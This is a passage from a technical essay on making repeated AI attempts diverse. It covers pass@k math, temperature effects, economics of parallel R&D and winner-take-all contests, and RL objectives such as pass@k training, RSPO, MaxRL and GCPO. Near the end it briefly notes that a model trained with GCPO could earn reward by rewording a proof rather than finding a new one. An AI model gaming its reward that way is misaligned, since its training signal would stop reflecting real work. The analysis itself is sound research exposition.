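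They explain the potential benefit by comparing independent attempts with an ideal set in which no two attempts ever succeed on the same occasion. For k attempts that each succeed with probability p, the ideal set's pass@k is kp, up to a maximum of 1. With four attempts and p = 0.2, that is 0.80, compared with 0.59 for independent attempts. The ideal is out of reach in practice, partly because the second model follows its outline only about 70% of the time.

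Across five sets of problems, the outlines raised pass@64 by up to 6.7 points. The largest gain rose to 13.4 points when the planner was trained to maximise the chance that at least one of its four outlines led to a correct solution. With the trained planner, 32 attempts did better on average than 64 ordinary ones.

The effect on single attempts varied. On problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the smaller model's pass@1 was 25.4% without outlines, 25.2% with untrained outlines and 27.5% with trained ones. A good outline can improve an attempt, so variety doesn't always make the first attempt worse, even though the crash example might suggest it does. But when the larger model wrote its own outlines without training, pass@1 fell from 37.2% to 31.6%, while pass@64 rose only from 65.6% to 66.7%.

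*MELD* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinator that gives initially identical AI scientists different research directions and learns from the best result the team finds. The system came first on 20 of 22 machine-learning tasks. All its agents also learn during the task, so the comparison with other systems doesn't show how much of the success is due to coordination.

### What temperature can and cannot do

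The usual way to make attempts vary is to raise the temperature. At each step, a language model scores every possible next token, and a sampling program divides the scores by the temperature, T, and turns the results into probabilities. If one token is r times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is r^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T. Raising the temperature therefore makes the probabilities more even, while lowering it favors the most likely tokens more strongly.

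Suppose a model makes repair A 90% of the time at temperature 1, which is odds of 9 to 1. At temperature 2, the odds fall to 3 to 1, so it makes repair A 75% of the time. If that were the only effect, pass@8 would rise from 0.83 to 0.96.

But the temperature applies to every token, including those where there is only one sensible choice. Suppose writing either repair takes 100 steps, and at a temperature of 1 the model has a 0.1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. It then completes 90% of attempts without one. At a temperature of 2, the chance rises to about 3% per step, and the model completes only 4% of attempts without a fatal mistake. When these mistakes are included, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 cuts pass@8 from 0.81 to 0.18.

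This helps explain why choosing different starting points can work better than raising the temperature. When Murali and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 2 with ordinary sampling, higher settings generally helped, but none matched DivInit at a temperature of 1. Wang and colleagues found something similar in programming, where varying the instructions improved results further at each temperature they tested.

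The best temperature also depends on the problem. Chow and colleagues tested Gemma 2B on mathematics problems and recorded which combination of temperature and number of attempts worked best for each. Easier problems did best at low temperatures, where even a few attempts were enough. Harder problems needed both a higher temperature and more attempts. The crash example would lead us to expect this. When a model's most common approach is usually right, there is little reason to try another, but when it is often wrong, extra attempts help little unless some of them try something different.

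### When variety is wasted

Variety helps with the crash because if repair A fails once, it will fail every time. Suppose instead that each attempt at repair A works with probability 0.6 and each attempt at repair B with probability 0.4, independently of the others. Two attempts at A then succeed at least once with probability 0.84, while one of each succeeds with probability 0.76. A single attempt has the same chances as before, but the best policy is now to make repair A every time, because a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success.

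To decide whether to mix approaches, a developer needs to know whether attempts using the same approach tend to fail on the same tasks. Average success rates don't show this, but the developer can check by running each approach several times on each task.

Variety also has no benefit once it is certain which action is best. Nishimori and colleagues show that if one action is certain to give a reward of 1 and the other 0, always taking the first is optimal for any number of tries. A ReMax objective with more than one try then only slows learning, because the gradient shrinks as the policy approaches the optimum.

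Some models may be too weak to make use of different starting points. DivInit's gain was only 2.8 points for the smallest model tested, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Mixing repairs also helps only if the tests can identify the one that works. If the user instead took a majority vote among the attempts, mixing would do no better than always making repair A.

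## Parallel research projects and winner-take-all contests

Long before language models existed, economists studied whether to pursue one approach or several. Some asked how a sponsor should fund projects that might fail. Others asked how contestants behave when only the winner gets a prize. Only the best result counts in both settings, but the amount of risk worth taking can differ.

### One sponsor with several projects

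In the 1950s, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, advised the US Air Force on how to develop new weapons. One of its main conclusions was that it may be most efficient to run competing projects in parallel during the early, cheap stages and choose among them later. Nelson modelled this conclusion in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) and published a journal version in 1961.

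Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Flight tests then show whether the design is good (probability 0.4) or poor (0.6). A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds n prototypes at once and finishes a good one if it has one. All n are poor with probability 0.6^n, so

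expected cost = 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6^n million dollars

expected time = 40 + 30 × 0.6^n months

| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost plus $1 million per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

The second prototype pays for itself even if time has no value. It helps only when the first design is poor and the second is good, which has probability 0.24, but it then saves $50 million. The average saving is $12 million, which exceeds the prototype's $10 million cost. A third prototype saves only $7.2 million on average, but it also saves about four months. Nelson assumed that each month of delay costs $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best choice.

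According to Nelson, the case for parallel projects is clearest when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, when it is very unsure which design is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The example shows why the last two conditions matter. If each design had a 90% chance of being good, the second prototype would save only $4.5 million on average. If a prototype cost $15 million, the second would no longer pay for itself. The size of the advance presumably matters because a large advance makes experience with older aircraft a poor guide to which design will work.

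The atomic bomb project met all these conditions. Scherer writes that US officials at first supported five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and kept four going into production. Their ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, the centrifuge was one of their two favourites, but they cancelled its production plant less than a year later.

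Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, combined studies of real projects with a computer simulation. They gave three reasons to pursue several approaches at once: to get better information for the final choice, to keep options open, and to hedge against a bad outcome. They also found that managers could collect the economic data needed to choose between parallel and sequential work, and that ignoring these data was likely to be costly.

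Best-of-n selection provides the hedge in Nelson's plan but lacks one of its savings. The Air Force finishes only one fighter, whereas a user who asks Codex for four solutions pays for four finished attempts. Nelson's plan also depends on the designs being different. If both prototypes had the same design, the project would be expected to cost $100 million and take 58 months, which is $10 million more than with a single prototype and no faster.

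### Parallel or one after another

Scherer's main objection to Nelson's analysis is that it leaves out projects run in sequence. The Air Force could build one prototype, test it, and start a second only if the first was poor. With up to three prototypes, this plan is expected to cost $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but it takes 65.7 months. Compared with building two prototypes in parallel, it saves $7.6 million and takes 15 months longer. The two-prototype parallel plan is therefore better if finishing a month sooner is worth more than about half a million dollars.

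Scherer also argues that the cost of delay should depend on the value of the finished product, because the product brings no benefits until it is finished. The more valuable those benefits are, the more projects a sponsor should run at once.

His own model has many cheap trials that are each unlikely to succeed. Each trial costs $1,000, takes a year and has a 1% chance of success. A success brings $25,000 a year until year 25, and the sponsor discounts future money at 6% a year. The sponsor can run all the trials in the first year or spread them equally over several years, stopping after a year with a success. Scherer calculated the most profitable number of trials for each schedule:

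| Years of trials | Most trials the sponsor might run | Chance of at least one success | Expected development time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 66% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 174 | 83% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 222 | 89% | 1.70 |
| 4 | 264 | 93% | 1.92 |

The two-year schedule plans for 174 trials but runs only about 123 on average, because the second 87 are skipped if one of the first 87 succeeds, which has a 58% chance of happening. That is about 15 more trials than the one-year schedule, and it raises the chance of success from 66% to 83%. Scherer found that moving from one year to two raised profits substantially, while a third or fourth year added little. For AI attempts, this suggests running a large batch, checking the results, and running a second batch only if the first fails.

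The equal batches simplify the calculation, but they are not the cheapest schedule. In a 1966 paper, Scherer looked for the cheapest way to reach a 95% chance of success within six periods, using projects that each had a 5% chance. The cheapest schedule started small and sped up, with 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and finally 17 projects. He also noted that the case for working in sequence is stronger if finished projects teach lessons that help later ones, while the case for working in parallel is stronger if projects can help one another as they run.

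A final experiment shows the cost of duplication. Scherer simulated a dartboard with 100 cells, each holding a different payoff. Most payoffs were small and a few were very large, as they are for real inventions. Each throw hit a random cell, and hitting the same cell twice earned nothing extra. About 36 of every 100 throws were wasted in this way. Scherer notes that if an organisation favours certain technical approaches, its throws will cluster, so it will waste more of them and earn less. (The dartboard adds up all the different payoffs instead of keeping only the highest, so its advice on how many darts to throw doesn't carry over to best-of-n.)

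### Contestants who win only by coming first

Suppose two programmers compete for a single prize. The stronger one's scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 5, and the weaker one's average 60. The weaker programmer wins 8% of the time if their standard deviation is also 5, and 26% of the time if it is 15. The wider spread also produces more very low scores, but losing by 40 points is no worse than losing by one.

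The stronger programmer should avoid risk. If they raised their standard deviation from 5 to 15 while the weaker one's stayed at 5, their chance of winning would fall from 92% to 74%.

If the same two people worked for a company that kept only the better program, the company would want either of them to take the risk. The expected best score is 70.3 when both have a standard deviation of 5, and it rises to 72.5 if just one of them, no matter which, raises it to 15. A team therefore benefits from risks that a leading contestant would refuse to take.

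*Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2004) shows that when there are more than two contestants, they should take more risk if fewer than half of them win and less if more than half do. Suppose eight equal contestants have a standard deviation of 5 and one of them raises it to 15. That contestant's chance of coming first rises from 12.5% to about 33%, but their chance of coming last rises by the same amount, so the change would be a mistake if everyone except the last got a prize.

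Gaba and colleagues give similar advice about correlation. A contestant should try to differ from the others when there are few winners, but it is safer to resemble them when there are many. In the two-programmer example, suppose the weaker programmer borrows enough of the stronger one's ideas that their scores have a correlation of 0.5. If both have a standard deviation of 5, the weaker one's chance of winning falls from 8% to 2%, because the two tend to do well or badly together.

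In *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, Nutz and Zhang (2021) give contestants a much wider choice than the bell curves considered so far. Each contestant watches a private score move randomly up and down and decides when to stop, but a score that reaches zero stays there. If the score has no overall trend, this is equivalent to choosing any distribution of non-negative scores with a fixed mean.

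With eight contestants, a mean score of 70 and a single prize, scores in the model's equilibrium range from 0 to 560. A score of x wins with probability x/560. Because this probability is proportional to the score, contestants cannot improve their chance of winning by gambling between higher and lower scores with the same average, so nobody has a reason to change strategy. Although the mean is 70, half of all scores are below 4.4, and the expected best score is about 299.

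Nutz and Zhang prove that a winner-take-all prize gives the highest expected top score in their model. It suits a sponsor who needs one excellent design, but not a sponsor who also cares about the other entries. If scores have no trend, a sponsor who wants the best possible fifth-place score out of ten does best by splitting the prize money equally among the top seven. If scores tend to fall over time, a winner-take-all prize can also lower the average score, because it encourages contestants to keep gambling for longer.

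Contestants who can see one another's progress may change their strategy along the way. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a contest that ends at a random moment, when whoever is ahead wins. Each of two contestants can advance steadily or take risky moves. The follower always takes risky moves, however low their average return, and drops out after falling too far behind. The leader usually plays safe if risky moves have a lower average return than steady progress. If risky moves have a slightly higher average return, the leader also takes them when the follower is close to giving up, hoping to force the follower out.

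### Whether contestants work less

A sponsor may be happy for contestants to take risks but not for them to work less. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, analyses a contest in which people choose both how much risk to take and how hard to work. Effort raises a contestant's average output but is a burden, while taking extra risk is not. In the only equilibrium, contestants take too much risk and put in little effort.

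Contestants take the risk because it lets everyone work less. When two equal contestants both have a standard deviation of 5, raising one's average by a point improves their chance of winning by 5.6 percentage points. When both have a standard deviation of 15, the same point adds only 1.9, because the outcome depends more on luck. Hvide proposes giving the top prize for the most moderate output instead of the highest, but that would defeat the purpose of a search for one exceptional result.

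Later models suggest that the low effort depends on Hvide's assumptions. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) also lets contestants choose both effort and risk, but finds that a winner-take-all prize maximises expected effort for many kinds of effort cost. *Gambling in Contests* (Ryvkin and colleagues, 2022) shows that letting contestants gamble freely, as long as their output cannot fall below zero, can raise both effort and earnings. The extra risk is not certain either. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) finds that overconfident contestants may take less risk than rational ones, because each believes they are the favourite.

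### Evidence from experiments and real contests

In *Grind or Gamble*, Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016) tested these predictions on 237 people in Copenhagen. Groups of three competed for prizes worth 360 Danish crowns in total. Each person could pay to raise their score's average, its spread, or both, each on a scale from 0 to 30. The researchers compared a single prize for the winner with three ways of dividing the money more evenly.

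With a single prize, people bought an average of 5.5 units of spread, compared with 3.8 to 4.8 under the other schemes. Theory predicted 10 units for the single prize and none for the others, so people responded in the expected direction but less strongly. Effort averaged 17.5 units with the single prize and 13.8 to 17.3 under the other schemes, so the single prize did not reduce it. The experiment does not directly test Hvide's model, because participants paid for spread, which is free in the model. Andersson and colleagues also describe a 2010 experiment by Nieken that was closer to Hvide's model. People who chose high risk in that experiment put in less effort, but about half still weren't choosing high risk after 27 rounds.

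Competition can even make people more careful. In *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024) asked 400 students to guess whether most of 15 hidden cards were red or green. Students could turn over 5 to 15 cards before each guess and 100 cards in total, so checking more cards per guess meant making fewer but safer guesses. Some students earned a fixed rate for their score, while others earned a higher rate for coming first in a group of five and a lower rate for coming last.

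When students knew nothing about how the others were doing, those in the competition turned over more cards per guess than those on the fixed rate. When they could see the others' strategies and scores, those in the competition turned over fewer. Brookins and colleagues also cite conflicting studies of fund managers. One found that managers who were behind the industry average at mid-year took more risk, while another found that the leaders did.

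The best field evidence on the effect of the number of contestants comes from TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 contests on 645 problems. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and automated tests scored their programs. TopCoder divided contestants into groups of up to 20, at random from 2004 onwards, and awarded prizes within each group. The researchers could therefore compare groups of different sizes working on the same problem.

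Scores were lower throughout the distribution in larger groups, which fits the idea that people try less hard when they are less likely to win. The highest score fell less than the rest because each extra contestant was another chance of an exceptional program. This benefit was greater for problems that drew on several areas of knowledge, and so had no standard solution, and for these problems larger groups produced better winning programs. The loss of effort mattered more for more routine problems. Adding contestants also discouraged people less when the problem was uncertain.

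### When AI attempts are a team and when they are rivals

When one finished model makes several attempts for the same user, the attempts are like Nelson's prototypes, because the user gains from the best result and no attempt gains by beating another. If two attempts make the same mistake, one of them is wasted. The discouragement seen in the TopCoder contests should not arise either, because each attempt comes from the same policy however many there are. An attempt also cannot take a big risk to catch up if it has no information showing that it is behind.

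A contest can arise when models from several companies make attempts for the same user, as in Cursor's command. The user still wants the best set of attempts, but each company wants the user to pick its own model's attempt.

Training can also turn attempts by one model into rivals. Suppose a training program gives a prize to the highest-scoring attempt in each group and splits it equally in a tie. In the earlier example of a crash, repair A works with probability 0.6 and repair B works otherwise. Suppose there are two attempts. If the other attempt makes repair A, making it too earns half the prize, while making repair B wins only 40% of the time. If the other attempt makes repair B, making repair A wins 60% of the time and repair B earns half. Repair A therefore earns more in both cases, and a model that training pushes towards higher rewards will learn to make it every time. The chance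 that at least one attempt succeeds is then 0.60, although the best shared policy reaches 0.76. (The program awards this prize even if both attempts fail. When only correct attempts share a reward, the model still learns to vary its repairs.)

With three attempts, an attempt starts to benefit from differing from the others, as Gaba and colleagues' rule about few winners would suggest. If the other two make repair A, the third receives an average reward of 0.4 for making repair B and a third for making repair A. The average rewards for the two repairs are equal when each attempt makes repair A 80% of the time. The probability that at least one of the three succeeds is then 0.79, compared with 0.88 under the best shared policy.

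The problem is that a prize for first place does not depend on how much the winner adds. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) identifies the same problem in patent races. The firm that makes a discovery first gets the whole patent, even if a rival would have made it a week later and society gains only that week. Each firm therefore has too strong a reason to hurry, and in Whitmeyer's model firms make discoveries sooner, and at greater expense, than a planner acting for all of them would choose.

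Among AI attempts, the same kind of prize can encourage too much caution. Of the two programming styles described earlier, the safe one averages 70 with an sd of 5 and the risky one averages 60 with an sd of 15. If seven attempts use the risky style, an eighth comes first about one time in six if it uses the safe style and one time in eight if it uses the risky one. A prize for first place therefore favours the safe style. But the safe attempt raises the expected best score by only about 0.8 points, while another risky attempt raises it by 1.1, because it wins less often but by a larger margin. To improve the group's best score, the program could reward each attempt by the amount it adds to the best of the others, as the ReMax objective does.

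## Training a model on the pass@k objective

If users will make eight attempts at a task and keep any that works, a developer can train the model for pass@8 instead of pass@1 by changing only how the training program calculates rewards.

For one prompt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Differentiating this with respect to the model's parameters gives

gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k − 1) × gradient of p

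The gradient of p is the pass@1 gradient, so training for pass@k multiplies each prompt's usual gradient by a weight, w = k(1 − p)^(k − 1). Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) point out in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that (1 − p)^(k − 1) is the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. A prompt therefore gets more weight when a correct attempt is likely to be the only one.

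| Success probability (p) | w for k = 1 | w for k = 2 | w for k = 4 | w for k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.0000008 |

With k = 8, a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time gets about 90 times the weight of one it solves half the time. Prompts it solves 90% of the time have almost no influence. The weight is above 1 for prompts it solves less than about 26% of the time. The model still learns nothing from a prompt it never solves, because none of its attempts is correct.

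These weights can produce the mixed policies described earlier. Suppose the training set contains many crashes with identical error reports, 60% due to cause A and 40% due to cause B. The model makes repair A 90% of the time and repair B the rest. Training for pass@1 raises the share of repair A towards 100%. With k = 2, a crash due to cause A has p = 0.9 and a weight of 0.2, while a crash due to cause B has p = 0.1 and a weight of 1.8. The pull towards repair A is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and towards repair B is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, so the model starts to make repair B more often. The two pulls are equal when it makes repair A 60% of the time, which is the best policy for two attempts.

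### Estimating the gradient from a group of attempts

The training program doesn't know p, so it has to estimate the gradient from a group of attempts. In the method of Walder and Karkhanis, called Pass@K Policy Optimization, the model makes n attempts at a prompt, with n at least as large as k, and the verifier finds that c of them are correct. The program then gives these rewards:

- A correct attempt gets k/n.
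- A wrong attempt gets k/n times the estimated pass@(k − 1) of the other n − 1 attempts.

The rewards above are averages over all the sets of k attempts that could be drawn from the n. A set succeeds if it contains a correct attempt, and each of its members then receives a reward of 1. Each attempt belongs to a fraction k/n of the sets. All of a correct attempt's sets succeed, while a wrong attempt's sets succeed only when at least one of the other k − 1 members is correct.

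Suppose n = 8, k = 4 and one attempt is correct. The correct attempt gets 4/8 = 0.50. For a wrong attempt, the other three members of the set come from the remaining seven attempts, and the chance that they include the correct one is 1 − C(6, 3)/C(7, 3) = 0.43. The wrong attempt therefore gets 0.50 × 0.43 = 0.21. If four attempts are correct, the same calculation gives 0.50 for a correct attempt and 0.49 for a wrong one.

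Only the difference between the two rewards matters on average. Giving every possible output the same reward has no average effect, because their probabilities add up to 1 and cannot all increase. The difference is 0.29 with one correct attempt and 0.01 with four. With five or more correct attempts, the difference is zero because any four attempts must include a correct one.

Walder and Karkhanis prove that the resulting gradient estimate is unbiased. A developer can add the method to an existing training program by changing the rewards just before each update.

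### Wrong attempts that earn a reward

*RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "hitchhiking", in which a wrong attempt is rewarded because another attempt succeeded. The problem is worst in the simplest form of pass@k training, where the program samples exactly k attempts and gives each a reward of 1 if any is correct. With k = 8 and p = 0.05, about 34% of sets succeed, most of them with only one correct attempt. About 85% of the rewards therefore go to wrong attempts.

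These rewards don't bias the training. A correct attempt always gets a reward and a wrong one gets it only when another attempt succeeds, so on average the model still learns to favour correct attempts. But rewarding wrong attempts adds noise, which takes many sets to average out. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* that the variance of this gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to k.

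A *leave-one-out baseline* reduces the noise. For each attempt, the program takes the reward of the whole set and subtracts the reward the set would have earned without that attempt. In a pass/fail task, the result is 1 if the attempt is the only correct one and 0 otherwise, so the reward follows the earlier rule that an attempt matters only if the others fail. The estimate remains unbiased because the subtracted amount depends only on the other attempts.

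The drawback is that many sets produce no reward. A set of k attempts contains exactly one correct attempt with probability kp(1 − p)^(k − 1), which is highest when p = 1/k. With k = 8, this probability is 39% at p = 0.125, but 3% at p = 0.5 and 7% at p = 0.01.

Tang and colleagues also tested a variant that subtracts the average of these rewards from each one. With eight attempts and one success, the correct attempt gets 7/8 and each wrong one gets −1/8, so training now also pushes the model away from the failures. This variant gives a biased estimate for pass@k. Their formula for what it optimises instead is equivalent to pass@(k − 1) when attempts are independent, so a developer who sets k = 8 is training for pass@7.

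Sampling more than k attempts gets more information from each prompt. RSPO gives a wrong attempt nothing and a correct attempt

(k/n) × C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)

The second factor is the estimated chance that the other k − 1 attempts in a set would all fail. Walder and Karkhanis reach the same formula for pass/fail tasks by subtracting a leave-one-out baseline within every possible set of k, and they used this version in their experiments. For n = 8 and k = 4, the rewards are:

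| Correct attempts (c) | Correct, no baseline | Wrong, no baseline | Correct, with baseline | Wrong, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 6 or more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions aim at the same gradient, but the one with the baseline never rewards a wrong attempt.

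Zhang and colleagues compared RSPO with the simplest method by training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. RSPO did better on all five sets of test problems. The simplest method did worse as k rose from 2 to 4 to 8, which we would expect if hitchhiking were the cause. With k fixed at 4, RSPO's results generally improved as the number of attempts per prompt rose from 4 to 32. The researchers recommend making at least twice k attempts per prompt.

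### Results from training for different values of k

Walder and Karkhanis trained Google's Gemma 2 model, in its 9-billion-parameter version, on competition mathematics. They made 16 attempts per problem and repeated the training for several values of k. These are the percentages of held-out problems solved:

| Trained for | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
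| pass@2 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 45.3 |
| pass@4 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| pass@8 | 26.8 | 33.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |

With two, four or eight attempts, the model trained for that number did best. Zhang and colleagues found a similar tendency with RSPO. A developer who expects users to make four attempts should therefore train for about four rather than the largest k available. The usual bonus for randomness was less effective, reaching 38.2% on pass@8.

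The gains can extend well beyond the k used in training. Tang and colleagues trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. Training for pass@8 instead of pass@1 raised pass@10 on the test problems from 35.1% to 41.7% and pass@100 from 39.8% to 51.8%, but lowered pass@1.

The results on easier mathematics problems were less impressive. The 70-billion-parameter model already had a pass@4 of about 90% on the training problems, so most sets contained several correct attempts and gave no reward under the leave-one-out baseline. An 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better on pass@4 during training, but this advantage did not clearly carry over to the test problems.

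The largest difference came from a task that was very hard for the models. Walder and Karkhanis used the easier public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which a model has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. Gemma 2 solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once during training for pass@1, and 84% during training for pass@8. On held-out puzzles, its pass@16 was 8% after training for pass@1 and 45% after training for pass@8.

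Walder and Karkhanis think better exploration is the likely reason. The size of the updates may also matter. When nearly every prompt is hard, nearly all the pass@8 weights are close to 8, so the main effect at first is to make the gradients about eight times as large. In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) warns that a larger step can be mistaken for a better training objective, and proposes comparing objectives at equal step lengths.

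### Training with the verifier that will choose

Pass@k training assumes that whoever chooses among the attempts will recognise a correct one. Chow and colleagues had already developed a method for cases where this may not be true, in a paper first posted in December 2024. The training program samples N attempts, selects the one the verifier scores highest, and checks whether it is correct.

If the chosen attempt is correct, the program raises its probability and lowers the probability of answers the verifier would have scored higher, since those could be chosen instead. If the chosen attempt is wrong, the program does the opposite. Over time, the model should produce fewer of the wrong answers that its verifier overrates.

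When the verifier is always right, the method simplifies to pass@N training. Chow and colleagues derive one version that learns from both correct and wrong attempts and another that learns only from correct ones. Both are equivalent to multiplying the pass@1 gradient by N(1 − p)^(N − 1), the same weight as before.

The experiments used Gemma 2B. Training with the verifier in the loop raised best-of-32 accuracy on mathematics from 26.8% to 30.8% but did not significantly improve pass@32. Training with the true reward raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0% but improved best-of-32 by much less. The developer therefore has to train for the selection method that users will have.

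On the HumanEval programming problems, training only on correct attempts raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%. These changes are modest and the model is old, but they were early evidence that training for one attempt can make a set of attempts worse.

### How much weight each objective gives to hard prompts

Pass@k is one of several objectives that give extra weight to hard prompts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another, called MaxRL. It starts from *maximum likelihood*, a standard principle in statistics, which here means maximising the average logarithm of p. Raising a success probability from 1% to 2% increases this average as much as raising one from 50% to 100%. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so the weight on a prompt is 1/p.

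The logarithm can be written as an infinite series, which gives

gradient of log p = gradient of pass@1 + (1/2) gradient of pass@2 + (1/3) gradient of pass@3 + …

The maximum likelihood gradient is therefore the sum of the pass@k gradients for every k, each divided by k. Training for pass@1 keeps only the first term of this sum, while MaxRL keeps the first n terms, where n is the number of attempts at each prompt.

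Ordinary training adds up the changes that would make each correct attempt more probable and divides the total by n, the number of attempts. MaxRL divides by the number of correct attempts instead. If one attempt in eight is correct, it counts for 1 instead of 1/8, and if four are correct, each counts for 1/4. If none is correct, MaxRL makes no update. More attempts make the estimate less noisy in both methods, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to maximum likelihood.

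The table also includes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training reasoning models. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The weight in the table applies when the program uses each group for a single update.

| Objective | Weight on a prompt | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
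|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pass@8 | 8(1 − p)^7 | 5.6 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| MaxRL, 8 attempts | (1 − (1 − p)^8)/p | 6.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/p | 20 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Pass@8 and MaxRL with eight attempts give similar weights to the hardest prompts and differ mainly on prompts that the model already solves fairly often. Pass@8 gives almost no weight to a prompt once the model solves it half the time, since eight attempts will almost always include a success. MaxRL still gives that prompt twice the weight that pass@1 would, so training continues to make single attempts more reliable. GRPO gives extra weight to very easy prompts as well as hard ones.

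Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that one can also derive the objective from the weight, and do so for a variant of GRPO with rewards adjusted to favour pass@k. With enough attempts per prompt, the variant maximises (2/k) × arcsin(√pass@k), which rises whenever pass@k does. As prompts get easier, its weights fall less sharply than those obtained by differentiating pass@k directly.

In one test of MaxRL, researchers trained very small models to find paths through computer-generated mazes. The model trained with MaxRL on 4 attempts per maze had a higher pass@k, at every k measured, than one trained for pass@1 on 128 attempts. The researchers also trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 math problems. MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both GRPO and the original model in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect verifier choosing among the attempts, it was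 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO. MaxRL currently works only for pass/fail rewards.

Zheng extends the scale with a weight of p^(−γ), where the developer chooses γ. A value of 0 gives pass@1, 1 gives maximum likelihood, and anything above 1 favours hard prompts even more. Zheng argues that a higher value is not always better. If the total step length is fixed, putting more of it into hard prompts leaves less for the others, which is wasteful if the model barely improves on the hard ones. A high γ also adds noise. With p = 0.05 and eight attempts, 66% of groups contain no success and most of the rest contain only one, so a large weight amplifies updates based on a single lucky attempt. Zheng supports this argument with proofs and stylised examples, not with trained language models.

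### Rewarding distinct correct solutions

All the objectives on this scale treat correct solutions to the same prompt alike. If a model has found two valid proofs of a theorem, its pass@k is the same whether it keeps using both or only one. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does distinguish between correct solutions, called Group Cooperative Policy Optimization (GCPO).

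GCPO first discards the wrong attempts. An encoder, which is a small language model, then turns each correct solution into a vector (a list of numbers). Solutions with similar meanings get similar vectors. GCPO then calculates a value for the group, which is higher when the vectors point in different directions. The value of m correct solutions ranges from ln(1 + mη) if they are identical to m × ln(1 + η) if they are completely different, where η is a constant the developer sets. With η = 1, three identical solutions have a value of 1.39 and three completely different ones have a value of 2.08.

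The program must then divide this value among the attempts. A leave-one-out baseline would undervalue duplicates. If two attempts use the same method, removing either one changes little, so both get little credit, even though the group would lose the method if both were removed. GCPO instead uses the *Shapley value* from game theory, which is the amount an attempt adds when it joins the group, averaged over all possible orders in which the attempts could join one at a time. Identical solutions share the credit for their method equally.

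Finally, GCPO divides the group's original total reward in proportion to these credits. Suppose three attempts are correct, two of them identical and the third completely different. With η = 1, the third gets 1.16 and the identical two get 0.92 each, whereas ordinary training would give each of the three 1. Wrong attempts get nothing, so an attempt can't earn a reward just for being different.

Pass@k training changes how much weight each prompt gets, while GCPO changes how correct attempts at one prompt share a fixed reward. If only one attempt is correct, it gets the whole reward, so GCPO has no effect. If most attempts are correct, a leave-one-out baseline for pass@k gives no reward, but GCPO can still train the model to keep using several methods.

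Chen and colleagues trained the same two sizes of Qwen3 model with eight attempts per problem. The smaller model's average score on five collections of mathematics problems was 35.3%, compared with 32.9% for DQO, an earlier method that also encourages diversity. These scores mostly measure single attempts, so the benefit extended beyond sets of attempts. But the method relies on the encoder to distinguish solutions that differ in substance. If the encoder gives different vectors to two versions of the same proof, the model can get a higher reward by changing its wording than by finding another proof.

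## Training for the single best result when scores are graded

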